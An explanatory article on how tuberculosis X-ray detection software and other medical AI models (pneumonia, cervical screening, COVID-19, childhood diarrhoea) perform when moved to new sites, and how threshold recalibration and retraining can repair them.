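The survey had collected sputum only from people with symptoms or a suspicious X-ray. Qin and colleagues expect this to make both sensitivity and specificity look better than they would be in the whole population. They are probably right about sensitivity, since some people with tuberculosis have neither symptoms nor a suspicious X-ray. But specificity more likely looks worse, because the study left out thousands of healthy people with clear X-rays, whom any product would easily have classified as negative. The study also had too few tuberculosis cases to distinguish products with similar results.

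### One product, three thresholds

CAD4TB, made by the Dutch company Delft Imaging, has had more independent testing than any of its rivals. Version 7 needed a threshold of 50 to catch 90% of cases in an earlier study at screening centres in Bangladesh, but a threshold of 3 to do the same in the South African survey. A South African programme that used the Bangladeshi threshold would have caught 64% of the cases in the survey, missing 93 people instead of 26.

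A third study, *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), tested the software on 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho. The software needed a threshold of 21, between those in the other two studies. The threshold was 27 for clinic patients with symptoms and 16 for the rest, who came from a household survey.

That pattern fits the spectrum problem, since a survey finds more people with mild disease than a clinic does. In the South African survey, 57% of the people with confirmed tuberculosis reported no symptoms, and a quarter of them had a CAD4TB score of 27 or less. A tenth of the cases scored below 3 out of 100, so even a threshold that low would have missed them. Milder disease probably isn't the whole explanation, because the studies also used different X-ray machines and selected people for testing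 in different ways.

Software updates also change the scores. On the images from South Africa and Lesotho, the threshold that caught 90% of cases was 52 for version 6 of CAD4TB and 21 for version 7. Version 7 was better, with a specificity of 65% instead of 55%, but a clinic that installed it and kept the old threshold would have missed many more cases. It would also have sent fewer people for testing, which a busy laboratory might well have mistaken for an improvement.

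Lunit's scores, by contrast, rose with newer software. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran successive versions on X-rays from community screening in Ho Chi Minh City. The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61, according to a review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), *Beyond overall accuracy*. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, so the share of healthy people sent for a test would have risen from 54% to 77%. With a new threshold, the updated software again caught 90% of cases, but it was not measurably better than the old version at correctly identifying healthy people.

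A programme also cannot copy the size of the correction from somewhere else. In the data behind *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, version 6 of CAD4TB caught 92% of cases at a threshold of 60. The Stop TB Partnership gives 88% for version 7 at the same threshold, a much smaller change than the one in southern Africa. The paper recommends evaluating each new release as if it were a new product.

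### A young man's 0.47 and an older woman's 0.89

The same score can mean different things for two people even when the same programme screens them with the same version of the same product. The clearest figures come from Uganda, where researchers screened 52,835 people with portable X-ray machines and qXR in tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* reports that, among people scoring 0.9 or more, 37% of those under 40 had a positive sputum test, compared with 16% of older people.

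The researchers then worked out the score at which one in 50 people would test positive. It was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women of 40 and over. Tuberculosis was about four times as common in the men as in the women. The disease was about equally common in the two age groups, but people of 40 and over were nearly three times as likely to score 0.1 or more, probably because they had more old scars and other lung disease.

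Setting separate thresholds by age and sex helped only slightly. The maker's recommended threshold of 0.5 caught an estimated 79.1% of cases, with a specificity of 94.8%. A stricter threshold of 0.65 for everyone caught 75.0%. At the same false-positive rate, the age-and-sex thresholds caught 76.9%. That 1.9-point difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers counted the faintest positive results as negative or added people from the early months of the study.

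The gain was small because 272 of the 382 people who tested positive scored 0.9 or more, and every scheme caught them. Changing the thresholds affected only people in the middle of the range, where there were few cases. Still, a clinic already knows everyone's age and sex, so it could find two more cases in every hundred with almost no extra effort.

Past tuberculosis is a harder problem, because the disease leaves scars that look like active infection. In the South African comparison, qXR at a threshold of 0.5 flagged 13% of people without active disease who had never had tuberculosis, and 63% of those who had had it before. To catch 90% of active cases, it needed a threshold of 0.14 among people with no previous tuberculosis and 0.34 among people who had had it. Even at 0.34, it flagged two-thirds of the people with past tuberculosis but no active disease. Using a different threshold for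 each group can make sensitivity equal, but it can't distinguish scars from active disease. Chen and colleagues suggest looking at earlier X-rays and the patient's history instead, but the X-ray comparison is possible only if the earlier images were kept.

Age has a similar effect, perhaps for the same reason. Eleven of the 12 products did better on people aged 15 to 34 than on those aged 55 and over. In southern Africa, the AUC of CAD4TB version 7 was 0.92 in the youngest group and 0.79 in people over 60.

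The evidence on HIV is less consistent. Advanced HIV can make tuberculosis harder to see on an X-ray, because a weakened immune system causes less of the damage that X-rays show. Most of the 12 products had lower AUCs in people with HIV, but only 65 cases were known to have HIV, and none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. Nzimande and colleagues found no clear difference either. But Chen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which the sensitivity of older versions of CAD4TB and qXR was 13 percentage points lower in people with HIV, and a Zambian trial in which sensitivity was 82% in people with HIV and 90% in others. Newer software may have narrowed the gap, or the newer studies may have been too small to detect it. Chen and colleagues advise that a low score should never stop a person with HIV from getting a test that a doctor would otherwise order, which seems sensible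 under either explanation.

### The people nobody tested

All the Ugandan sensitivity figures depend on a guess about how many people who scored below 0.1 had tuberculosis. The researchers asked for sputum only from people who scored 0.1 or more, so nobody knows how many of the 43,886 people who scored lower (83% of participants) had the disease.

This is partial verification, in which a study applies the reference standard to only some people, chosen partly by the model's own score. To calculate sensitivity, the researchers assumed that 0.1% of the low scorers would have tested positive, a rate based on another Ugandan study that had tested everyone. They then repeated the calculation with 0.3%, the estimated share of all Ugandan adults who would test positive.

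The following round numbers come close to the published results:

| | If 0.1% of low scorers are positive | If 0.3% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Cases scoring 0.1 or more | 300 | 300 |
| Cases scoring below 0.1 | 34 | 102 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 | 90% | 75% |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | 79% | 66% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The software and the X-rays are the same in every column. The AUC falls as more cases are hidden because hidden cases score below 0.1, as do about 84% of healthy people. The researchers assigned the hidden cases at random among these low scorers, so a hidden case outranks only about half of that 84%, or 42% of all healthy people. A case scoring above 0.1 outranks about 97.5% of healthy people. The AUC is the average of these percentages across all cases. With a tenth of cases hidden, it is 0.9 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0.42, or about 0.92. With a quarter hidden,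 it is about 0.83.

It is hard to say which column is closer to the truth. The 0.3% figure looks pessimistic, because it describes the whole population and people with clear X-rays should have less tuberculosis than average. But the team chose neighbourhoods where it expected a lot of tuberculosis, and it found the disease in 0.7% of everyone it screened. In the lowest band it tested, scores from 0.1 to 0.19, 0.8% of people were positive, so the rate just below that band could plausibly be somewhat above 0.1%. Finding out would require sputum tests from many people, because even among 3,000 low scorers we would expect only three cases at a rate of 0.1% and nine at 0.3%.

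Some people with tuberculosis have clear X-rays. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* reports that in a rural South African district, a radiologist judged the X-rays of 19 out of 99 confirmed cases to be normal. A lower threshold might catch a few such people, but no threshold will reliably detect tuberculosis from an X-ray that shows no sign of it.

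Partial verification distorts specificity as well. In earlier studies, qXR's specificity was between just under 50% and 62% at thresholds that caught 90% of cases. In the Ugandan study, it was estimated at 84% at about the same sensitivity. Most of that gap is probably because the earlier studies counted only people who had had a sputum test, which meant people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays, while the Ugandan study also counted the tens of thousands with clear lungs. Both sets of figures are valid, but a programme manager who used the lower ones to plan a mass screening campaign would order far too many tests.

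Large surveys can rarely avoid the problem. In Kenya's national survey, only 14.5% of the 61,848 people with usable X-rays had a sputum test. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* uses a statistical model to estimate the missing results from each person's age, sex, symptoms, history and X-ray reading, as well as the available sputum results. It estimates that CAD4TB version 6 could detect 95% of cases with a specificity of 83.3%. Such a model is better than ignoring the untested people, but its estimates depend on its assumptions. For a survey in Lesotho, Chen and colleagues report that estimates of tuberculosis prevalence ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the untested people were handled.

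A sputum test can also miss tuberculosis in people who take it. Chen and colleagues describe a study of people living with tuberculosis patients, in which a single routine Xpert test found seven of the 23 who already had the disease. After more testing or follow-up, more than 30% of those with a high CAD score and a negative first test turned out to have tuberculosis. A study that stopped at the first test would have counted them as the software's false alarms.

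### Four ways to set a threshold

Tuberculosis programmes call threshold setting "calibration". The Stop TB Partnership's guide *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology* describes four strategies for this, which differ mainly in how much laboratory testing they need.

| Strategy | What the programme does | Whose sputum it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Set and forget | Takes a threshold from the maker, a publication or past experience, and keeps it | People above the threshold |
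| Reactive adjustment | Starts the same way, then moves the threshold when something looks wrong | People above it, and some below it who have other signs of disease |
| Iterative threshold setting | Chooses a target, tests people in rounds, and moves the threshold after each round until it meets the target | Everyone in the sample, or only those above the threshold, depending on the target |
| Full WHO study | Tests a representative group and compares every possible threshold | Everyone in the study |

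"Set and forget" works only if local patients resemble those used to set the threshold. The guide does not generally recommend it, but accepts that a programme with no money or staff for anything else may have no choice. The gap between 50 in Bangladesh and 3 in South Africa shows how large the error can be.

With reactive adjustment, staff lower the threshold by 0.05 to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) if many people below it turn out to have tuberculosis, and raise it if too few laboratory tests come back positive. This takes little statistical skill. Staff always know how many tests are positive, but they learn about cases below the threshold only if a doctor or radiologist sends some low scorers for a test anyway. If this never happens, staff will see reasons to raise the threshold but hardly any to lower it.

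Google and the Stop TB Partnership designed the iterative method for programmes that cannot stop for research first. Staff pick a starting threshold and a target, such as 90% sensitivity or a given reduction in tests. They test a sample of the people they screen, calculate how far they are from the target, and move the threshold. They then repeat the process, adding each new sample to the earlier ones. They need sputum only from people above the threshold if the target is a reduction in tests or a share of positive results, but they also need it from people below the threshold if the target is sensitivity. The method also requires somebody with solid statistical training.

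WHO wrote its toolkit with TDR, a research programme on tropical diseases that it hosts. The study it describes has five steps:

1. The programme decides where and on whom it will use the software. A threshold for a city hospital will not do for miners or a rural district.
2. It enrols everyone eligible who comes through the door, with no selection by symptoms or score beyond the programme's normal rules.
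3. Each person has an X-ray, a CAD score and one or two sputum tests, whatever the score.
4. Staff load the results into a free online tool, along with the local prevalence and the price of a test. The tool calculates the missed cases, unneeded tests and costs at each threshold.
5. The programme picks the threshold whose consequences it can accept.

The hard part is finding enough people with tuberculosis. The toolkit's minimum for software that should catch 90% of cases is 138 confirmed cases, which gives a margin of error of five percentage points either way. If 20% of a clinic's patients have tuberculosis, a study must enroll 690 people to reach that minimum. At the toolkit's example rate of ten tests a day and 20 working days a month, one site would need about three and a half months and US$9,000 of Xpert tests. In a community where 2% have the disease, the same study would need 6,900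 people, which would take one site nearly three years and cost about US$90,000 for the tests alone. According to the toolkit, the cost may be prohibitive where prevalence is below 1%.

Setting separate thresholds for people with HIV or past tuberculosis would require a full-sized sample of each group. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) describes WHO as recommending "short" local studies, followed by another check after any substantial software update. But a local study is not short at 2% prevalence, and CAD4TB went from version 6 to version 7 in about three years, so a slow study could finish just as its threshold went out of date. The X-rays and sputum results would still be useful, because staff could run the new version on the old images. The toolkit's template consent form already asks patients to allow this.

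The toolkit's cheaper design needs only 276 people, with and without tuberculosis, selected from existing records. But records from a tuberculosis clinic mostly describe people who were ill enough to go there, so a threshold that catches 90% of the tuberculosis cases in those records may catch a far smaller share in a village. The toolkit tells programmes not to use clinic records to set a threshold for community screening. For programmes that buy CAD4TB through the Stop TB Partnership's supply service, Delft Imaging offers a one-time analysis of up to 200 local images, half from people with tuberculosis and half "normal". If "normal" means clear lungs, the set leaves out the scarred lungs that cause many false alarms.

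Whichever strategy a programme follows, it may need the manufacturer's help. The Stop TB Partnership notes that only the manufacturer can change the threshold inside the software. Staff who can see the raw score, however, could presumably apply their own threshold by hand.

### A ranked list in Manila

Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, was screening people from a truck in Tondo, a very crowded and poor district of Manila, and wanted to add CAD4TB version 7. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the charity chose a starting threshold without any new laboratory tests.

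Radiologists on the truck had been reading the X-rays and had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test. The team ran the software on the 641 stored X-rays and sorted the scores from highest to lowest. The 224th score was 27.03, so using a threshold of about 27 would send the same number of people to the laboratory as the radiologists had. The team started slightly lower, at 25, as a precaution.

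The other limit was the laboratory, which could take 30 samples a day from the truck. The truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. With a backlog, some people might have left before their results arrived, because many in Tondo move around for work. The team also bought an extra Xpert machine, and later a second, and hired a technician for each. A programme that can afford it can add laboratory capacity like this instead of raising the threshold.

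In the first two weeks the software referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%. At a threshold of 28 it would have referred 29, so the team moved to 28. The rate then stayed between 32% and 34% for nearly eight months, and 15.2% of the tests were positive. At that point the team looked at the results by score:

| CAD4TB score | People tested | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–27 | 53 | 1 | 1.9% |
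| 28–31 | 473 | 7 | 1.5% |
| 32–35 | 347 | 12 | 3.5% |
| 36–39 | 317 | 10 | 3.2% |

Moving the threshold to 32 would have saved 402 tests over the period and missed seven of the 340 cases found. Those seven had taken an average of about 57 tests each to find, compared with six to seven for all 340. The team raised the threshold to 32 in July 2023. Over the next few months the software referred 24.7% of people, and 17.4% of the tests were positive.

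The maker's recommended threshold of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests on the same data but missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%. The paper's discussion gives 15.5%, but that figure covers only the step from 50 to 60. The team considered this unacceptable. The Manila study is convincing evidence that an afternoon's work with old X-rays can produce a better threshold than the maker's default.

The evidence is less convincing about how many cases the programme missed. The sorted list contained as many people as the radiologists had referred, but they were not necessarily the same people. Staff noticed such disagreements. One put their confidence in the software at 70 out of 100 because it cleared some X-rays on which they could plainly see something. Radiologists could overrule the software and send the person for a test anyway.

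Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. Raising a threshold can't catch a larger share of the same patients, so the two figures presumably describe different groups. More importantly, both figures can only cover people who had a sputum test. People who scored below the threshold were normally tested only if they reported symptoms, and in the Philippines' 2016 national survey 26% of people with tuberculosis had no symptoms. The seven missed cases are the ones the team had already found at the lower threshold.

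While the threshold was 28, the software scored 5,386 people below it and found 392 cases above it. If 0.5% of the low scorers had tuberculosis, that would be 27 more cases, and the sensitivity would be about 94%. If 2% did, there would be 108 more, and the sensitivity would be 78%. The programme could not distinguish these possibilities using its daily counts, because the referral rate and the share of positive tests would be the same in both. In the South African survey, a quarter of confirmed cases scored 27 or less on the same version of the software. Tondo may well be different, but we can't tell from the Manila data.

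Chen and colleagues recommend testing a random sample of people with low scores and scaling up the result. In Manila, a sample of one in ten low scorers would have been 539 people. Three positive tests among them would point to about 30 missed cases, though with so few positives the true number could be from about six to 90. Even this imprecise estimate would show whether the programme was missing a handful of people or a substantial share of its patients. The 402 tests that the higher threshold saved would have covered three-quarters of the sample.

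## What happens when patients or equipment differ from the training data?

A tuberculosis programme with a badly placed threshold can move it, as the team in Manila did. That works as long as the software still gives most sick people higher scores than most healthy people. If a new camera or a new kind of patient disrupts this ranking, no threshold will work well, and somebody has to retrain the model or collect different information about the patient.

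The AUC puts a rough limit on what a new threshold can recover. Suppose the scores of sick people and of healthy people each follow a bell curve, with the same spread. Then

specificity = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(sensitivity))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If a programme insists on catching 90% of cases, a model with an AUC of 0.95 will clear about 85% of healthy people. At 0.80 it will clear 46%, and at 0.60 only 18%. At 0.50 it will clear 10%.

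The direction of the errors also helps show whether scores have only shifted or the model is ranking local patients less accurately. When local scores run low and the threshold is unchanged, sensitivity falls but specificity rises. If sensitivity falls without a compensating rise in specificity, the ranking is worse.

### Good ranking, useless threshold

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, one of the American hospitals in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study. They tested the networks on 720 X-rays from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

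The better of the two networks still ranked cases well at Stanford and in Hanoi. Its average AUC over eight findings was 0.857 at the NIH and 0.824 at Stanford (95% confidence interval 0.794 to 0.853). Over the ten findings shared with the Hanoi data, its average was 0.829 at the NIH and 0.893 in Hanoi (0.881 to 0.905). The higher score in Hanoi probably reflects more accurate diagnoses in the test data, not a better reading of the images. Five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi diagnoses, while the NIH ones came from automated searches of radiology reports.

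The thresholds did much worse. At the NIH, the same network caught 42.4% of X-rays showing oedema, which is fluid in the lungs. At Stanford it caught 0.8%, or one case in 121, and the other network caught none. Yet the AUC for oedema at Stanford was above 0.82, so a lower threshold would have found most of those cases with a tolerable number of false alarms. For some other findings, sensitivity rose. The second network's sensitivity for atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, went from 49.5% to 70.0%. The thresholds therefore needed to be corrected separately for each finding.

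A move between two rich American institutions, one of them Stanford, was enough to cause this. Tuberculosis models show the same weakness. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), thresholds chosen to catch 95% of cases in one set of X-rays still did so in only four of 16 tests on a different set, and in two of those four, the model flagged nearly everyone.

### Pneumonia models trained in Guangzhou

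Children make up about 3% or less of the large public collections of chest X-rays, according to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*. Researchers who want to detect childhood pneumonia often instead use a collection of 5,856 images from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, China.

Togunwa, Babatunde and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of pneumonia in children through chest radiographs using artificial intelligence*, trained a network on 5,232 X-rays that they describe as American and tested it on 190 from Ibadan, Nigeria. But their training set has 3,883 X-rays with pneumonia and 1,349 without, the same numbers that Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) give for the Guangzhou collection in *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia*. Xin, Li and Yi (2021), in *Limited generalizability of deep learning algorithm for pediatric pneumonia classification*, also attribute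 5,232 training images to Guangzhou. The model therefore almost certainly moved from China to Nigeria, so Togunwa and colleagues' preferred explanation, a gap between equipment in high-income and poorer countries, needs rethinking.

The AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.65. The study gives no confidence intervals, but a standard approximation based on 97 children with pneumonia and 93 without puts the lower AUC between about 0.57 and 0.73. Sensitivity fell from 98% to 48% (roughly 39% to 58%). Specificity hardly changed. It was about 67% on the Guangzhou test images, inferred from the published figures, and 69% in Ibadan, where the network correctly classified 64 of the 93 children without pneumonia. Because sensitivity fell without a matching rise in specificity, a new threshold would not have restored the network's earlier performance.

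The test was also easier than work in a real clinic. The researchers left out children with complications or other lung diseases, so the network only had to tell uncomplicated pneumonia from clear lungs.

In what they call fine-tuning, Togunwa and colleagues trained the network on the Guangzhou images again, this time adjusting more of its layers. Accuracy on those images reached 100%, but sensitivity in Ibadan dropped to 24%. This shows that more training on images from one place can make a model worse at detecting disease in another. The study did not test retraining on Nigerian X-rays.

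Moving a model within one country can cause similar failures. Yao and colleagues report that a standard network's performance fell from 80 to 50 when they moved it from the Guangzhou collection to a children's hospital in Hainan, another Chinese province. The Guangzhou X-rays are tidy, with the lungs filling the frame. In Hainan, children lay in all sorts of positions, and some X-rays included the hand of the doctor holding the child still. National income seems to matter less here than how carefully the training X-rays were selected.

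In *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries*, Nazim-E-Alam (2026) ran a larger test of another Guangzhou-trained model and evaluated its ranking of cases separately from its decision threshold.

| | Guangzhou | Bangladesh | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.976 | 0.798 | 0.742 |
| Sensitivity at the Guangzhou threshold | 95.1% | 6.2% | 0% |

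The 3,257 X-rays from Bangladesh were enough to estimate that AUC to within about 0.015, and there were 1,077 X-rays from Vietnam. If a hospital in Vietnam had installed this model as delivered, it would never have detected pneumonia.

Part of the trouble was an extreme threshold, set at 0.99997 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, a summary of the study by the software company PYCAD. The model scored most Guangzhou pneumonia images above that threshold, so slightly lower scores abroad put nearly every child below it. But a lower threshold, also chosen on Guangzhou images, would still have caught only 69% of cases in Bangladesh and 16% in Vietnam.

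Nazim-E-Alam then adjusted the model's scores using 163 labelled X-rays from Bangladesh. The method, Platt recalibration, stretches and shifts all the scores by the same rule to match observed frequencies. The AUC stayed the same, sensitivity rose to 88.3%, and specificity fell to 47.9%.

That is about as good as possible with this ranking. For a model with this sensitivity, the bell-curve formula predicts a specificity of 50% at this AUC and about 95% at the Guangzhou AUC. The repair therefore fixed the threshold completely, and the remaining false alarms come from the worse ranking. PYCAD's verdict that the ranking "still looks usable" is generous.

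The published alert rate implies that about 73% of the Bangladeshi children had pneumonia. The false alarms would be more obvious in an ordinary clinic, where fewer children would have it. If 20 in 100 had pneumonia, the repaired model would flag about 18 of them, along with about 42 healthy children.

Some of the model's remaining ability to rank images may not come from the lungs. PYCAD reports that the model still reached an AUC of 0.72 in Bangladesh when given only the background of each image, and 0.67 when given only the border. It also reports that retraining the last part of the network on 326 Bangladeshi images improved the AUC no more than recalibration did. More extensive retraining might have done better.

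The African and Asian results are not independent, because the models tested were trained on the same few thousand images. They are stronger evidence about that collection than about childhood pneumonia software in general.

### A new phone or a new country?

Cervical cancer kills about 300,000 women a year, about 90% of them in low-resource settings. WHO recommends screening for human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of the disease. Many women with HPV never develop cancer, so in poorer clinics a health worker dabs the cervix with dilute acetic acid and looks for suspicious patches. Even experts have mediocre accuracy with this method.

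*Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening* describes a model that sorts photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or worse. Its developers used 17,013 images of 9,462 women from several countries, taken with digital single-lens reflex cameras and with cerviscopes, which are cameras designed to photograph the cervix.

In *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024) tested the model on photographs of 580 women from Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand. Health workers took all the photographs with one type of phone, the Samsung Galaxy J8. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.60 for separating precancer from everything else, and from 0.88 to 0.65 for separating normal from everything else. The model classified no photographs as normal,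 although 204 of the women were normal. The text gives no confidence interval for the drop, but if each woman counts once, the interval around the 0.60 should be about 0.55 to 0.65.

The model's errors were consistent, which made them harder to notice. Two photographs of the same woman got nearly the same score, as they had with the old cameras, so a clinic that tested the software by photographing people twice would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

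Because the camera and country had changed together, Ahmed and colleagues trained another version to separate their effects. They used the original images plus phone images from every country except Bolivia, then tested it on the Bolivian women, so that only the country was new. The AUC for precancer was 0.79, close to its original value. The team also plotted the original model's internal summary of each image. The phone images formed their own cluster, within which the countries were mixed. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the camera matters more than the country, and that a model already trained on images from a camera needs no retraining for a new country.

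The claim about the phone is probably right, but the claim about countries rests on very little evidence. Only 15 of the 88 Bolivian women had precancer, so the 0.79 could be anything from about 0.65 to 0.93. In separating normal cases from the rest, the new version scored 0.70, but its range of about 0.59 to 0.81 includes the unrepaired model's 0.65. The study also lacks the most direct test, which would be to use the original model with an original camera in a new country and change nothing else.

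Next, the team added phone images from a few women at a time to the training set and tested each version of the model on 230 other women from the same six countries. The model, which sorts cases into three categories, got 65.7% wrong with images from 65 women added and 27.8% wrong with images from 350. The AUCs levelled off at around 0.9.

That last figure may overstate the model's performance. All 154 Brazilian women had precancer or worse, while in Cameroon 85 of the 100 women were normal, and in Kenya 109 of 122 were indeterminate. Across all 580 women, a rule based only on country would reach an AUC of 0.92, both for precancer and for normal. The pneumonia networks at Mount Sinai relied on the same kind of shortcut. The jumbled countries in the plot suggest that the original model wasn't picking up on location, but retraining would have strongly rewarded doing so. The Bolivian result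 is small, but it is better evidence that retraining worked, because everyone in that test came from one country.

Phones can take good enough pictures. *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images* reports an AUC of 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) for a model built on phone images from Zambia. The researchers tested it only within the same study, so it may do worse in another country or on another phone.

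### From the emergency department to intensive care

During the pandemic, researchers in Oxford built a model to identify patients with COVID-19 from their first blood tests and vital signs, hours before the laboratory result. They trained it on 114,957 patients from before the pandemic and 701 with confirmed infections. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) applied a version of it at two infectious-disease hospitals in Vietnam, using only the 14 measurements that hospitals in both countries recorded.

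In four groups of British hospitals, this version had an AUC of about 0.76 to 0.82. The team then compared several ways of using it in Vietnam:

| AUC (95% confidence interval) | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.577 (0.551–0.604) | 0.515 (0.491–0.541) |
| Missing blood tests filled in from similar British patients | 0.590 (0.563–0.617) | 0.522 (0.497–0.544) |
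| New model trained on local patients only | 0.664 (0.613–0.716) | 0.662 (0.604–0.717) |
| British model retrained on local patients | 0.707 (0.654–0.756) | 0.650 (0.623–0.675) |

The last row shows transfer learning, in which the researchers started from the British network and adjusted it using local cases. This worked better than training from scratch in Ho Chi Minh City and about equally well in Hanoi. They trained on the earliest fifth of each hospital's patients, about 360 people in Ho Chi Minh City and 320 in Hanoi, and used another fifth to set the threshold. A few hundred local patients were therefore more useful for training than 115,000 British ones.

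The unchanged model caught most COVID-19 cases in Vietnam, but it also flagged most patients without the disease. Yang and colleagues had set the threshold in Britain to catch 85% of cases, and the model caught 90.8% in Ho Chi Minh City and 83.1% in Hanoi. Specificity was only 13.9% and 15.9%, respectively. In Hanoi, the model flagged 83% of patients with COVID-19 and 84% of those without it. Its positive predictive value in Ho Chi Minh City works out at about 76%, barely above the 74.7% of patients there who had the disease.

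Yang and colleagues did not test a new threshold on its own in Vietnam. They had tested one in an earlier study that moved the model between British hospitals, where transfer learning worked better than changing the threshold. A new threshold would not have helped in Hanoi, because the model's ranking of patients there was close to random.

Differences between the patients explain much of this. The British data covered everyone admitted through an emergency department, including people with broken legs. The Vietnamese data came from intensive care units at hospitals that took the worst COVID-19 cases, and most of the patients without COVID-19 had another serious infection. Bacterial pneumonia, like COVID-19, disturbs blood counts and breathing. Yang and colleagues also note that most of the British patients were white and the Vietnamese patients were not, but they had too little demographic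 data to test whether that mattered.

The data also had recording problems. One patient's haemoglobin was listed as 11 grams per litre, a level barely compatible with life. The true value was perhaps 11 grams per decilitre, entered in the wrong column. Doubtful diagnoses did not explain the model's poor performance, at least in Hanoi, where the AUC was 0.492 among patients with a definite laboratory result.

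Even a perfectly repaired model might have been of little use in these wards because, as Yang and colleagues concede, doctors in Vietnam usually know the diagnosis by the time a patient reaches intensive care. A fairer test would have used people arriving at a general hospital.

### Five questions about diarrhoea

Most childhood diarrhoea needs fluids rather than antibiotics, which don't work against viruses. Clinics rarely have the laboratory to identify the cause, so they prescribe antibiotics anyway. *External validation of a mobile clinical decision support system* (Garbern, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) tested a phone app that estimates the chance that a child's diarrhoea is purely viral. The app uses the child's age, arm circumference and breastfeeding status, whether the child has vomited or had blood in the stool, and the time of year.

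The model, which estimates the chance that a patient has a virus, was built on data from seven African and Asian countries, where its AUC was 0.83. At new clinics in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and Bamako, Mali, the AUC was 0.754 (0.665 to 0.843). The interval includes 0.83, so the model may not have performed worse at the new clinics, but a substantial drop is also possible. Its estimates were too high on average, which recalibration could correct.

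This model performed well at new clinics compared with the X-ray and COVID-19 models, but it had several advantages. It uses only a few inputs, which a nurse can record with a tape measure and some questions, so it did not have to handle images from an unfamiliar camera. The health systems were also largely familiar, because Bangladesh and Mali were both among the seven countries in the training data and the researchers picked clinics close to the original sites. The model also came with a seasonal curve for each country.

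The combined AUC of 0.754 slightly overstates the model's performance, which was 0.742 within Mali and 0.710 within Bangladesh. Viruses alone caused 63% of the diarrhoea in Dhaka and 22% in Bamako, so knowing the country helped with the ranking. The drop in Bangladesh may be real, since *Clinical predictors for etiology of acute diarrhea in children in resource-limited settings* gives an average AUC of about 0.86 at Asian sites for an earlier version, above the new Bangladeshi interval (0.595 to 0.825). Both this interval and the combined one are wide because the laboratory could not determine the cause in a third of the children, including more than half of those in Mali.

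The numbers for Bangladesh also leave out the first weeks, when nurses asked whether the child had been vomiting and parents said yes even if the child had only brought up some milk or rehydration fluid. All 73 families in the analysis who heard that wording answered yes. Including them lowers the Bangladeshi AUC from 0.71 to 0.61, and the AUC among those 73 alone was presumably lower still. After the nurses changed the wording, 12 of 57 families said no. The fix didn't require any change to the model. The problem was also detectable without waiting for stool tests, since a question that always gets the same answer can't distinguish one child from another.

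### Which repair for which failure

The bell-curve formula puts these moves on one scale. The table shows what share of people without the disease each model would clear if a programme reset its threshold to catch 90% of people with the disease. A model that guessed at random would clear 10%.

| Move | Where it was built | New site, new threshold | New site, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult X-rays, NIH to Stanford (average finding) | 59% | 51% | Not tried |
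| Adult X-rays, NIH to Hanoi (average finding) | 52% | 68% | Not tried |
| Viral diarrhoea, to new clinics | 53% | 38% | Not tried |
| Childhood pneumonia, Guangzhou to Bangladesh | 94% | 46% | No clear gain |
| Childhood pneumonia, Guangzhou to Vietnam | 94% | 36% | Not tried |
| Childhood pneumonia, Guangzhou to Nigeria | 79% | 23% | Not tried with local images |
| Cervical precancer, old cameras to phone | 51% | 18% | 44% (Bolivia) |
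| COVID-19, Britain to Ho Chi Minh City | 38–50% | 16% | 30% |
| COVID-19, Britain to Hanoi | 38–50% | 11% | 23% |

These estimates are based on published AUCs, so the uncertainty in those AUCs carries over. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, but where studies report specificity after repair, the formula's estimates are within a few points of the reported values.

A new threshold is enough to fix the adult X-ray models, and recalibration would probably fix the diarrhoea app. Both repairs need only some local cases with confirmed diagnoses and a little arithmetic, and they leave the software unchanged.

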